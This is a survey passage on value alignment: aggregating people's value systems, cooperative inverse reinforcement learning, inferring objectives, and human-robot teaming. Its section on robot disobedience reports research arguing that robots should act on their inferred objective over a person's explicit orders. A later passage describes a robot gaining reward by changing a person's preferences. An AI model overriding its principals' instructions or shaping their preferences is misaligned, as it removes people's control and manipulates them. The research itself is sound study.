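*Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) shows why combining people's rankings of values is not enough. Two people may both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. A city that used their combined ranking would put security first and still not know what to do about guns. Combining their interpretations of security as well may still not give an answer. If one person rates carrying a gun at 1 for security and the other at −1, the average is 0, so security gives no reason for or against guns even though it is the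 most important value.

### Finding out what each person values

Enrico Liscio and colleagues call the whole task of finding and combining people's values value inference. Abia and colleagues describe it as identifying the values relevant in the context, then estimating each person's value system, and finally aggregating these systems. Health is relevant to choosing a meal, for example, but benevolence rarely is. Researchers usually look for the relevant values in texts about the issue. Software can do this automatically or help people do it, as in Liscio and colleagues' Axies method.

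How a person ranks values also depends on the context. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) point out that someone may value freedom over safety but reverse the order during a pandemic. They also argue that people find it easier to choose between concrete options than between abstract values, which is a reason to estimate values from choices.

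In 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân consulted its residents on energy policy through a Participatory Value Evaluation, an online exercise in which citizens assess policy options. Policymakers and a panel of 45 citizens drew up six options, such as having the municipality take the lead or leaving matters to the market. Each participant divided 100 points among the options and explained their choices in writing. The designers then picked out the five values mentioned most in these explanations: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

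Siebert and colleagues devised the method that turns one participant's answers into a value system. It starts from a table, the same for everyone, of which values are relevant to which options, and corrects it in three steps:

1. Suppose a participant supports two options to which both nature and cooperation are relevant, but justifies one with nature and the other with cooperation. The method keeps only the value that the participant mentioned for each option.
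2. If a participant justifies an option with a value that the table does not list for it, the method adds that value and removes the listed one that the participant passed over.
3. The importance of a value is the number of points that the participant gave to options for which it is relevant. If two values tie and the participant mentioned only one of them, that one ranks higher.

In one example, a participant gives the first four options 30, 40, 10 and 20 points. Cost-effectiveness gets a score of 100, nature 90, leadership and cooperation 80 each, and self-determination 70.

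This counting method favours values that the analysts consider widely relevant. The starting table links cost-effectiveness to all six options but leadership to only three. Cost-effectiveness therefore begins with all of a participant's points and can lose its place at the top only through the corrections.

### From the median to the midpoint

To combine the systems, Lera-Leri and colleagues look for the consensus that is closest to everyone's answers. What counts as closest depends on a number p, which they call the ethical principle. Suppose three people give a value weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The consensus is the x that minimises

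(|x − 0.1|^p + |x − 0.2|^p + |x − 0.9|^p)^(1/p).

| p | Consensus | Sum of the three gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 (the median) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 (the mean) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| ∞ | 0.5 (the midpoint) | 1.1 | 0.4 |

With p = 1, only the total gap matters, and Lera-Leri and colleagues call this setting utilitarian. A higher p gives larger gaps more weight, so the consensus moves towards the person at 0.9. When p is infinite, only the largest gap matters, and they call this setting egalitarian because it does as much as possible for the person farthest from the consensus.

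The full method finds a consensus for every number in the value systems, first for the interpretations and then for the preferences. It can also give some people's answers more weight than others. Lera-Leri and colleagues show that this is a form of regression, in which everyone's answers are placed in one long column and the solution is the consensus with the smallest errors, as measured by the p-norm. Linear programming solves it for p = 1 and p = ∞, a weighted mean solves it for p = 2, and an iterative algorithm solves it for other values of p.

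Like the largest-loss score in Elessar, the egalitarian setting is based on individual ratings, so it gives someone who is 0.4 away from the consensus on one rating priority over someone who is 0.3 away on ten. Abia and colleagues instead measure how far each person's whole value system is from the consensus, which could give the second person priority.

### Results for energy policy

Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the value systems of 795 participants in the energy consultation. The average position of each value in the combined ranking, where 1 is the top, was:

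| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The egalitarian ranking is a five-way tie, which was almost inevitable. If one participant ranks a value first and another ranks it last, its midpoint is 3, regardless of how the other 793 rank it.

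The interpretations, which record whether each participant considers a value relevant to an option, came out worse. The mean gives the share of participants who do, such as 45% for leadership when the municipality takes charge and 40% for self-determination when residents generate their own energy. No share reached half, so the median was 0 for all 30 combinations of value and option. The egalitarian setting gave 0.5 for all 30. Neither result distinguishes one policy from another, even when combined with a ranking of values, so only the settings between these two were useful for choosing a policy in this consultation.

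Moving from the utilitarian to the egalitarian setting cut the largest gap in the rankings from three positions to two and raised the average gap by up to 8%. In the interpretations, it cut the largest gap from 1 to 0.5 but raised the average gap. The paper reports a sevenfold rise, but its table of means implies an increase from about 0.09 to 0.5, which is closer to fivefold.

### Results for 34 countries

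The same paper uses the European Values Study, a large survey, to combine the value systems of 34 countries for two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A country's preference for religiosity is the share of its people who say religion is important in their lives. Its interpretations of the two values are the views of its religious and non-religious citizens on divorce and on same-sex couples as parents. Lera-Leri and colleagues present this as a simplified illustration. Religious people's views on divorce also don't quite measure whether divorce promotes religiosity.

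A consensus above 0.5 in this table favours religiosity:

| p | Every country counts equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, the combined result for Europe favors permissiveness at p = 2 and religiosity at p = 3. The egalitarian result, where p is infinite, is halfway between Georgia, at 0.94, and Czechia, at 0.22. Germany, at 0.36, has no effect on it despite its size, because population weights drop out as p goes to infinity. Non-religious people's combined view of same-sex parents also changes sign, from 0.187 at p = 1 to −0.077 at infinity.

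The effect of p depends on the data. The results for the countries are practically egalitarian above about p = 7, whereas in the energy consultation this takes a p of 13 to 15. Lera-Leri and colleagues recommend plotting how far each consensus lies from the two extremes. The plots help a decision-maker see the effect of each p, but someone still has to choose which one to use.

### Guidelines for choosing a method

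Abia and colleagues offer advice on this choice. Their main application is participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and vote on ways to spend part of a public budget. Few people take part (137,622 in Paris in 2023, or about 6.5% of the population), and some studies suggest participants are usually wealthier than average. A value system that represents the whole city could correct for this bias in the votes.

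They recommend the utilitarian setting when people's values are fairly similar, and the egalitarian one when a minority might otherwise be ignored. Their example is a proposal to replace stairs with ramps, which matters a great deal to a few people and not at all to most. If richer people are overrepresented, they suggest an intermediate p, though they concede that the right one is hard to find. One weakness of the ramp example is that a high p helps people with unusual values, whereas a wheelchair user may have ordinary values but a much greater need for the ramp.

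They advise combining people's individual interpretations of a value when these differ only slightly, and using one shared interpretation for everyone when people hold opposing views. But with guns and security, somebody would then have to decide whether guns make people safer, which is what the two sides disagree about.

They also suggest leaving out of the consensus any value whose interpretations differ too much. A city using this rule to plan its crime policy might have to leave out security. Splitting the value into "public security" and "private security" seems more promising, because people would then disagree about how important each one is, which a ranking can express, rather than about what "security" means.

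Abia and colleagues also consider replacing the calculation with deliberation, as in a citizens' assembly. Participants may compromise voluntarily or discover arguments they had overlooked. But deliberation is slow, its outcome depends on who takes part, and groups can suppress dissent or drift towards extremes.

### Several agreements instead of one

Even a well-chosen consensus may match nobody's values. In the example with three people, nobody holds the mean of 0.4 or the midpoint of 0.5. Liscio and colleagues raised this problem for value inference in general, since people may cluster around several positions. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) address this in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* with a method that produces several agreements.

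Each person has a table of ratings, a set of weights on the values, and two limits on how far they will concede, one for the ratings and one for the weights. The method then works as follows:

1. It links any two people whose ratings and weights differ by less than the smaller of their limits.
2. Each person moves slightly towards the people they have links to, and slightly back towards their own original position. The pull back weakens over time.
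3. The method drops links between people who are now too far apart and adds links between people who have come close enough.
4. It repeats these steps until the positions settle. People who still have a connection, directly or through others, form a group with one shared value system.

The agreement is the one that maximises the group's total utility. A person's utility is 0 if the group adopts their own system and falls as the agreement moves away from it:

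utility = −(sum over all ratings of ((agreed rating − own rating) ÷ (1 − own weight on that value))²)

Utility for the weights works the same way. Dividing by 1 minus the weight makes people more reluctant to compromise on values they care about. In one example, four friends rate a private car for safety at 7, 3, 3 and 1, and give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. If all four agreed on a rating, it would be about 3.06. The plain average is 3.5, but the second friend, who cares most about safety, pulls the agreed rating towards 3.

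Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the same consultation, with 876 participants, and on 36 countries from the European survey. They set everyone's limits at a quartile of the distances between all pairs of value systems, or at the maximum distance, rather than asking participants how far they would concede.

| Limit on concessions | Groups in the energy consultation | Groups of countries |
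|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | Omitted |

The lowest limit split the energy participants into one large group and many small ones, often with a single member. The researchers preferred the median limit, which gave nearly the same range of utilities with far fewer groups. The eight groups ranked the policies very differently. Becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands was the best option for one group and the worst for another.

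The survey data make the case against a single consensus more clearly. One group consists mainly of Eastern European countries, along with Italy and Portugal, and the other is mostly Western European. On same-sex parents, the combined ratings are −0.62 for religious and −0.38 for non-religious people in one group, and 0.11 and 0.32 in the other. The 2024 paper's mean for all countries is −0.22 and −0.03, which describes neither group. (The 2026 paper attributes the higher ratings to the more religious group, but in the 2024 data, religious countries such as Georgia and Croatia give low ones, so the labels are probably swapped.)

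In both cases, smaller limits gave more people high utilities and narrowed the range of utilities. The paper shows these gains mostly in plots, so their size is hard to state. Some gain is inevitable because utility measures only how close an agreement is to a person's own views. A method that put each person in a separate group would score perfectly. The measure doesn't count the drawbacks of having several agreements, and the municipality may still need one energy policy. The researchers suggest different policies for different areas, which works only if the members of a group live near one another.

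### Do the groups become blocs?

Sorting people by similarity could entrench divisions. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues reply that the groups aren't permanent, since people can keep finding new neighbours and forming new links. But their own tests weaken this reply, because the groups stayed apart even though everyone could already reach everyone else at every step. Two groups would merge only if their members changed their views or agreed to concede more, and meeting more people within the model causes neither. The researchers also mention designing election campaigns aimed at each group, which could harden the divisions.

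The method may also move people farther than they agreed to go. The problem definition requires each agreement to stay within every member's limits, but the published procedure compares people's current positions with one another, not with their starting positions. Suppose four people with equal weights rate an option at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and each will concede up to 0.35. Each is close enough to the next to be linked, so they all meet at 0.45, and the two at the ends have moved 0.45, which is more than they agreed to. Also checking the distance from the starting position would prevent this but would probably produce more groups.

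### People first or values first?

The result can also depend on the order of averaging. Suppose Ann gives security a weight of 0.9 and cost a weight of 0.1, and Ben does the reverse. For security, Ann rates letting residents carry guns at 1 and Ben rates it at −1. Both rate it at 0 for cost, and both rate better street lighting at 0.2 on each value.

Suppose a city scores guns and lighting by multiplying the weight people give security by their rating of each option. If each person's score is worked out first, guns get 0.9 from Ann and −0.1 from Ben, an average of 0.4, and beat lighting, which gets 0.2. If the city averages the weights and ratings first, security has a weight of 0.5 and guns a rating of 0, so guns score 0 and lighting wins. Averaging the weights and ratings separately loses the fact that Ann, who likes guns, also cares more about security. The two methods give the same mean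 when everyone has the same weights or the same ratings.

López-García, Criado and Such (2026), in *Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty*, pool people's ratings on each value and then combine the values with an adjustable average. At its most pessimistic, this average scores an action by its worst value. If one person rates an action 1 and 0 on two values and another rates it 0 and 1, pooling first gives 0.5 on both values, so the action scores 0.5. Taking each person's worst rating first gives a score of 0. Pooling first therefore hides that each person rated the action 0 on one value. For measurable values, such as cost, López-García and colleagues reduce this problem by recording the pooled rating as a range from the lowest answer to the highest.

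Abia and colleagues propose minimal decision divergence, the principle that the combined system should lead to choices as close as possible to those that people's own systems would produce. This keeps the link between a person's weights and ratings, but the work grows with the number of possible actions, and they had no working method when they proposed it. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say that their limits on concessions put the principle into practice. However, those limits apply to ratings and weights, and two people with very similar value systems can still choose differently when two options are nearly tied.

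### Who gains by misreporting?

Someone who knows how the averaging works may try to exploit it. In the example with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, suppose the third person claims 1.0. The mean rises from 0.4 to 0.43 and the midpoint from 0.5 to 0.55, both closer to the 0.9 that person wants. The second person can reply by claiming 0, and so on until everyone reports an extreme. The median stays at 0.2 however much the third person exaggerates. They can move it only by claiming less than 0.2, which lowers it further from 0.9.

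This protection applies to only one number at a time, but a policy's score depends on both weights and ratings. A resident who wants guns allowed because they enjoy shooting could claim to care more about security than they do, if most people think guns promote security. Estimating values from choices discourages some lies, because a participant in the energy consultation would have to take points away from the options they like. But the written reasons also affect the estimate, and anyone can write a false reason without giving up any points.

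The method with several agreements adds another opportunity for manipulation, because people who give a value more weight have more influence over how the group interprets it. If the friend who rated the car at 7 claimed a weight of 0.6 on safety instead of 0.2, the agreed rating would rise from 3.06 to about 4.12, and a claimed weight of 0.9 would raise it to about 6.55. The limits on concessions offer some defence, since such an extreme claim may leave the friend outside the group.

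The egalitarian setting is the easiest to exploit. If 1,000 residents give a value a weight of 0.2 and one gives it 1.0, the consensus is 0.6. Abia and colleagues recommend this setting to ensure that minorities are heard, and the utilitarian one when a few people only want to undermine the process. Both groups appear in the data as a few answers far from the rest, so whoever sets p needs other information to tell them apart.

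## How do a person and a robot infer each other's objective?

People can gain by exaggerating their values when those are averaged with other people's, but a person gains nothing by misleading a robot that serves only them, because the robot is more useful the better it knows what they want. Few people can state their objective precisely, though, so the robot has to infer it from what they do.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this rules out most of what a good teacher does. Making a cup of coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee. A teacher would also point out the spare coffee and explain the danger of leaving the pot on the hot plate, even though neither makes this cup any faster.

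### A game with one shared reward

Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), extends the Markov decision process to a game between a person and a robot. Each player has a set of actions, and the next state depends on what both of them do. The game also has:

- a set of possible objectives, written θ, and a reward function that depends on θ as well as on the state and the actions
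- the initial probabilities of each state and objective
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

At the start, a state and an objective, θ, are drawn at random. The person and the robot both know the probabilities, but only the person sees θ. At every step, both see the state, choose an action, see what the other did and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so the designer doesn't need to reward teaching or learning separately.

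In the paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person goes first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot sees this choice, then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, they would make two staples. A robot that treats this as an expert's choice learns only that θ is below 0.5, so its average estimate is 0.25 and it makes 90 staples. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is exactly 0.5, because an expert would make that choice only then, and it makes 50 of each.

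| Person makes | Reward from person's items | Robot makes | Reward from robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. In general, making one of each brings a total of 51 and making two staples brings 92 × (1 − θ), so one of each is better when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, it beats two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.55. A robot that knows this no longer takes "one of each" to mean that θ is exactly 0.5, but the average over the range is 0.5, so it still makes 50 of each. Neither player then has a reason to change strategy.

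Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that behaving like an expert is not always the best response to a robot that expects an expert. But teaching changes the person's choice here for only about 11% of the possible values of θ, and it raises the average total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3.

They also simulated a navigation task in which a person first steers a robot around a grid, and the robot then continues alone from a random position. An expert heads straight for the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. A demonstration meant to teach also visits a second good area. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did significantly better after the teaching demonstrations. However, the teacher was a program that knew how the robot learned.

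Finding the best pair of strategies means solving a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker cannot see part of the state, here the objective θ. An imagined coordinator tells both players what to do without knowing θ, so it must give the person an instruction for every possible objective. With ten actions and ten objectives, there are 10^10 such sets of instructions at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shrinks the problem by an exponential factor by using the fact that the person knows the full state, including θ. Its method also drops the requirement that the person be perfectly rational.

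The coordinator is only a calculation device. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed strategy, and leave open how the person and the robot would arrive at matching strategies on their own.

### Reading actions as lessons

Fisac and colleagues replace the prior agreement with a model from cognitive science of how people teach and learn. It works as follows:

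1. The person tends to choose actions that lead to a high total reward for the team. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the expected total and β measures how rational the person is.
2. Q depends on what the robot currently believes about θ, so the person takes into account what each action will teach it.
3. The robot uses the same probabilities to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.
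4. The robot takes the action with the highest expected Q under its beliefs.

Q depends on how the robot updates its beliefs, and the update depends on Q, so the method solves for both together, working backwards from the end of the task. Fisac and colleagues call the person pedagogic, although the person teaches only as far as it helps with the task. They call the robot pragmatic, after the way listeners infer more from a remark than its literal meaning.

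In a demonstration set in a simulated kitchen, the person wants soup, but the robot initially thinks they want salad, which needs spinach. The person waits on their second turn. A literal robot assumes the person is acting as if the robot already knew the recipe, so it doesn't infer that they want soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach by now.

With four possible recipes, the pair cooked the right meal this often:

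| Simulated person | Expert person, literal robot | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, both methods do about as well as guessing among four recipes. The person was simulated and behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot expected, so these figures show what the method can achieve when its model of the person is right. Both the person and the robot differ between the columns, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

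Even two ideal players may settle on different conventions. If a person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, pressing blue for the blue object seems natural, but pressing blue for the red one works equally well if both players expect it. Fisac and colleagues note that people usually converge on the obvious convention and that robots will need to do so too.

### What if people aren't teaching?

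In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is worse for a robot to take a teacher literally or to read a lesson into ordinary behaviour. In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

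Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that walking on the grass is allowed or forbidden, then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot lowers its probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A pragmatic robot lowers it to 0, which is a serious error if the person just happened to take the pavement.

Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game with a shared payoff, a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a person who isn't teaching. They define a teacher as someone who does at least as well with the literal robot as a person who isn't teaching does. The literal robot's interpretation is the best one for a person who isn't teaching, so the pragmatic robot can't do better with that person.

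They then tested both robots on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Each person crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours that were each either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. Some people were scored only on their own route, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would be added to their bonus. The literal robot inferred the safe colours more accurately for both groups, although the difference was not significant for the people who were trying to teach.

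One reason is that only 70% of the people trying to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In a simulation with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%. That would still have beaten the literal robot, so the real participants must have departed from the model in other ways too. Giving the pragmatic robot a model that fitted people's behaviour better did not help.

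Milli and Dragan explain that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse at revealing objectives. In their example, one model makes a set of nine observations four times as likely as another does. It correctly treats an ambiguous action as equally likely under both objectives, so the action tells the robot nothing. The second model wrongly makes the action twice as likely under one of the objectives. But the action occurs three times in the data, and in two of those cases the person does have that objective, so the second model gives the true objectives a higher joint probability, 0.148 against 0.125. (The paper prints an extra factor of 2/3 in the second model's figure, which would reverse the result.)

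### Learning in both directions

CIRL assumes that the person can tell what the robot believes. In *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can do this and whether explanations from the robots help.

In one game, a human commander sends three robot scouts across an unknown 20-by-20 map. The mission has four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. The commander receives weights for these goals. The scouts can't see the weights and begin by weighting all four goals equally. In each round, every scout proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects each proposal but cannot steer the scouts directly.

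The scouts update their estimate in two steps. First, they assume the commander is more likely to accept a route the more it improves the overall plan under the true weights. If the commander approves a route towards a half-explored circuit, for example, the weight on investigating devices goes up and the others go down. Second, they assume the commander is also trying to teach them, so they compare the feedback with the seven other combinations of answers the commander could have given and move the estimate further in the direction that makes the actual combination the most helpful one. Doing this exactly would require the true weights, so the scouts substitute their estimate from the first step.

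The scouts always propose the plan they currently think best. They might learn more by proposing a plan they are less sure of, but Yuan and colleagues worried that this would make them seem unreliable. Proposing the best plan also reveals their estimate of the commander's objective. If the scouts propose three routes that ignore suspicious devices, the commander can tell that they undervalue the devices.

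The participants were students at two Californian universities. One group saw only the proposals. Another also got a brief explanation, for example that a route was in the top 1% for saving time. A third got a full explanation that included the route's drawbacks and changes in the scouts' estimate. The program adjusted the form of the explanations to each person's satisfaction ratings.

| Group | Rank correlation of scouts' estimate with true weights | When people's estimate of the scouts' weights settled | Average playing time |
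|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | No improvement | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanations | 0.4 | 75% of the way through | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | 50% of the way through | 32.3 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that two orderings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, 0.5 means that the scouts ordered 75% of the pairs of goals correctly, and 0.2 means 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yuan and colleagues report that the scouts' estimates converged a quarter of the way through the game, after about four rounds of feedback, meaning that the estimates stopped improving while still far from perfect.

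Explanations helped people and scouts understand each other. Full explanations helped people understand the scouts better than brief ones did, but the extra ten minutes did little for the scouts' learning, where the difference between 0.4 and 0.5 was not significant. Yuan and colleagues suggest that players may have been too busy to use the additional detail, or that accepting or rejecting three routes is too crude a reply to convey it.

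The results cover 135 people, after the researchers removed 19 for failing attention checks and 13 as outliers, seven of them from the group with full explanations. If the outliers were people whose scouts learned unusually badly, the averages somewhat overstate how well the scouts learned. The scouts used the same learning rule in all three groups, so the experiment can't show whether assuming that people teach was an improvement.

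The commanders were assigned their weights, so the researchers had a correct answer to compare with, but this made the task easier than finding out what people want. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) instead let participants form their own weights, so there was no correct answer to check against. Yuan and colleagues found no difference in trust between their groups.

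### When should a robot disobey?

A person may give a robot an order that doesn't serve the goal the robot has inferred. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person prefers and acts on its estimate.

Suppose someone prefers coffee but presses the wrong button on a drinks robot a quarter of the time. An obedient robot brings the right drink three quarters of the time. A robot that knows the error rate multiplies its odds that the person prefers coffee by 3 after each coffee order and divides them by 3 after each tea order. Starting from even odds, after seven orders for coffee and two for tea, the odds are 243 to 1. If the next order is for tea, the odds are still 81 to 1, so the robot brings coffee.

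Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that acts on its average estimate of a person's objective never does worse, in expectation, than one that always obeys, as long as its model of the person is right. The two robots behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the inferring robot eventually gains over the obedient one, but the longer it takes to learn, because each order is weaker evidence of the objective.

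A wrong model can reverse this result. Suppose the person prefers coffee but orders tea when a certain friend visits, and the robot's model does not include guests. The robot will treat the tea orders as mistakes and bring coffee instead. In simulations with randomly generated choices, a robot whose model lacked features the person cared about disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than an obedient one. Extra, irrelevant features were much less harmful. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still ended up gaining as much as possible.

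Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed the order if that order were its only evidence. It estimates the feature weights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the order most probable. If its model is adequate, the answer should nearly always be yes. The answer is no when no weights can justify the order. For example, if three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features, no weights make the middle one the best choice, so a person who orders it probably cares about something else. If the robot often finds such orders, it continues to obey.

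In simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. But the check would not detect the friend in the drinks example, because each tea order, taken alone, fits someone who likes tea.

Milli and colleagues conclude, from proofs and simulations alone, that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean towards obedience while their models are unreliable. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that machines exist to carry out people's will but should be able to make the right decision autonomously. They add that operators should not always accept a refusal, because machines are also sometimes wrong.

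### How wrong can the model of the person be?

These methods all depend on a model of how people choose, and most assume that people are roughly rational. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example of a short-sighted person on a grid who collects a small reward nearby because they can't see a much larger one farther away. A robot that assumes rough rationality concludes that the two rewards are about equal. In simulations, the kind of irrationality made some difference even when the robot knew which kind it was, but using the wrong model did much more harm. Some kinds of irrationality even made the person's objective easier to infer.

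A robot can also be wrong about what options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a shopper who buys the product in the flashy package because they couldn't properly assess a cheaper one. A robot that doesn't realise this will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst for their true objective among the options the robot thinks they had, and the robot learns the opposite of what they want.

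Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that tiny errors in a robot's model of human behavior can cause large errors in the objective it infers. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, people could behave arbitrarily close to the robot's model and still cause a very large error. But this requires them to deviate from the model at exactly the actions that the robot happens to observe.

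Under a condition that rules out such cases, Hong and colleagues prove a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The model's error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the situations that people encounter. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action changes with the objective. The condition roughly requires that if changing a reward makes an action less attractive, changing it further in the same direction does not make the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. But in their tests on grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, which included demonstrations by real people, small modelling errors didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

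This supports working on better models of people, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the bound concerns the reward function. Hong and colleagues note that in some environments, a small error in the reward can lead to much worse results. They also assume that enough data would identify the true reward, which isn't always the case.

### New sources of evidence about objectives

The models above also assume that the designer knows which features matter, such as the four goals in the scouting game. Language can help relax this assumption, because people can mention what they care about. *Masked IRL* (2025) trains a single reward model on demonstrations and language. The model takes the instruction as an input, with the aim of generalising to instructions it has not seen. Other ways of adapting to individuals need a new reward function for each preference, and learning just one can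 take thousands of comparisons from people. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses language models in household robots that must satisfy both a person's preferences and physical constraints.

A robot can also infer a person's objective from corrections. Earlier methods compare the path the robot planned with the path the person pushed it onto. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) also uses when the person stepped in. Comparing the corrected behaviour with what it replaced was particularly good for inferring the goal, and comparing the states leading up to a correction was good for predicting when people would intervene. Combining the two worked well for both tasks, including for people who were not in the training data. Timing can mislead if the person was looking away or couldn't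 reach the robot, because the robot may then misjudge what options the person had.

### Objectives that change

In CIRL, θ is drawn at random once and never changes. But even a person with a fixed objective may need time to learn how to achieve it. Someone with a new coffee machine might make bad coffee for a week, and a robot that assumes they are competent may conclude that they like bad coffee. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a robot that watches such a learner. In one version, the learner's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero. In the other, the learner's behaviour approaches rough rationality over time. They prove that some inference methods have guarantees in these settings, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

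A person's tastes can also change, perhaps because of the robot. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process so that θ can change and the machine's actions can influence it. The same step may then be good by the old objective and bad by the new one. Suppose a robot keeps serving coffee to a tea drinker until they prefer it. A robot scored on the person's final tastes can score well by changing them, while one scored on their original tastes will ignore a genuine change of mind. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

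Because values change, McKinlay and colleagues describe alignment as a cycle in which designers can reconsider which values they identified and how they implemented them when problems appear in the running system. Repeating the inference would keep the drinks robot up to date with its owner's taste for coffee, but would not reveal that the robot had created that taste.

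## Who should adapt to whom in a human-robot team?

A robot that has inferred what a person wants still has to decide whether to act on it. The person may have chosen a poor way of doing the job, and people also adapt to the machines they work with, so the robot doesn't have to do all the adapting.

### Shared expectations

Psychologists who study human teams explain smooth cooperation by shared mental models, or matching expectations about the task and about one another. According to Lim and Klein (2006), Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, proposed that a team is most likely to be effective if its members share four such models. One covers the equipment and another the team's procedures and strategies.

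Bisbey et al. give the example of surgical teams, in which nurses and physicians with a shared model can anticipate one another's needs and know whom to turn to when a problem arises. Teams without one may miss the signs of a problem or skip steps. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) explain that medical and military teams need their members to have similar models because their work is urgent and each member's actions depend on the others'.

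Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-robot cross-training*, cite earlier research in which human teams whose members had similar mental models did better than teams whose members had more accurate but less similar ones. A robot that follows the best plan may therefore be a worse partner than one that follows a slightly worse plan that its human partner expects.

Nikolaidis and Shah put the idea in a form a robot can compute, using a Markov decision process for a job in which a person places three screws and a robot drills them. The state records the progress of the work. The robot's policy, which gives its action in each state, represents its role. The transition probabilities represent its expectations of the person, because the state that follows the robot's action depends on what the person does next.

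This gives two measures of how well the models match. For the first, the person says which screw the robot should drill at each stage, and the researchers count how often the robot's policy agrees. The second is the robot's uncertainty about the person's next move, measured by entropy. If the robot assigns a 50% chance to each of two moves, the entropy is 1 bit. If it assigns 90% to one and 10% to the other, the entropy is about 0.47 bits.

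### Learning by switching roles

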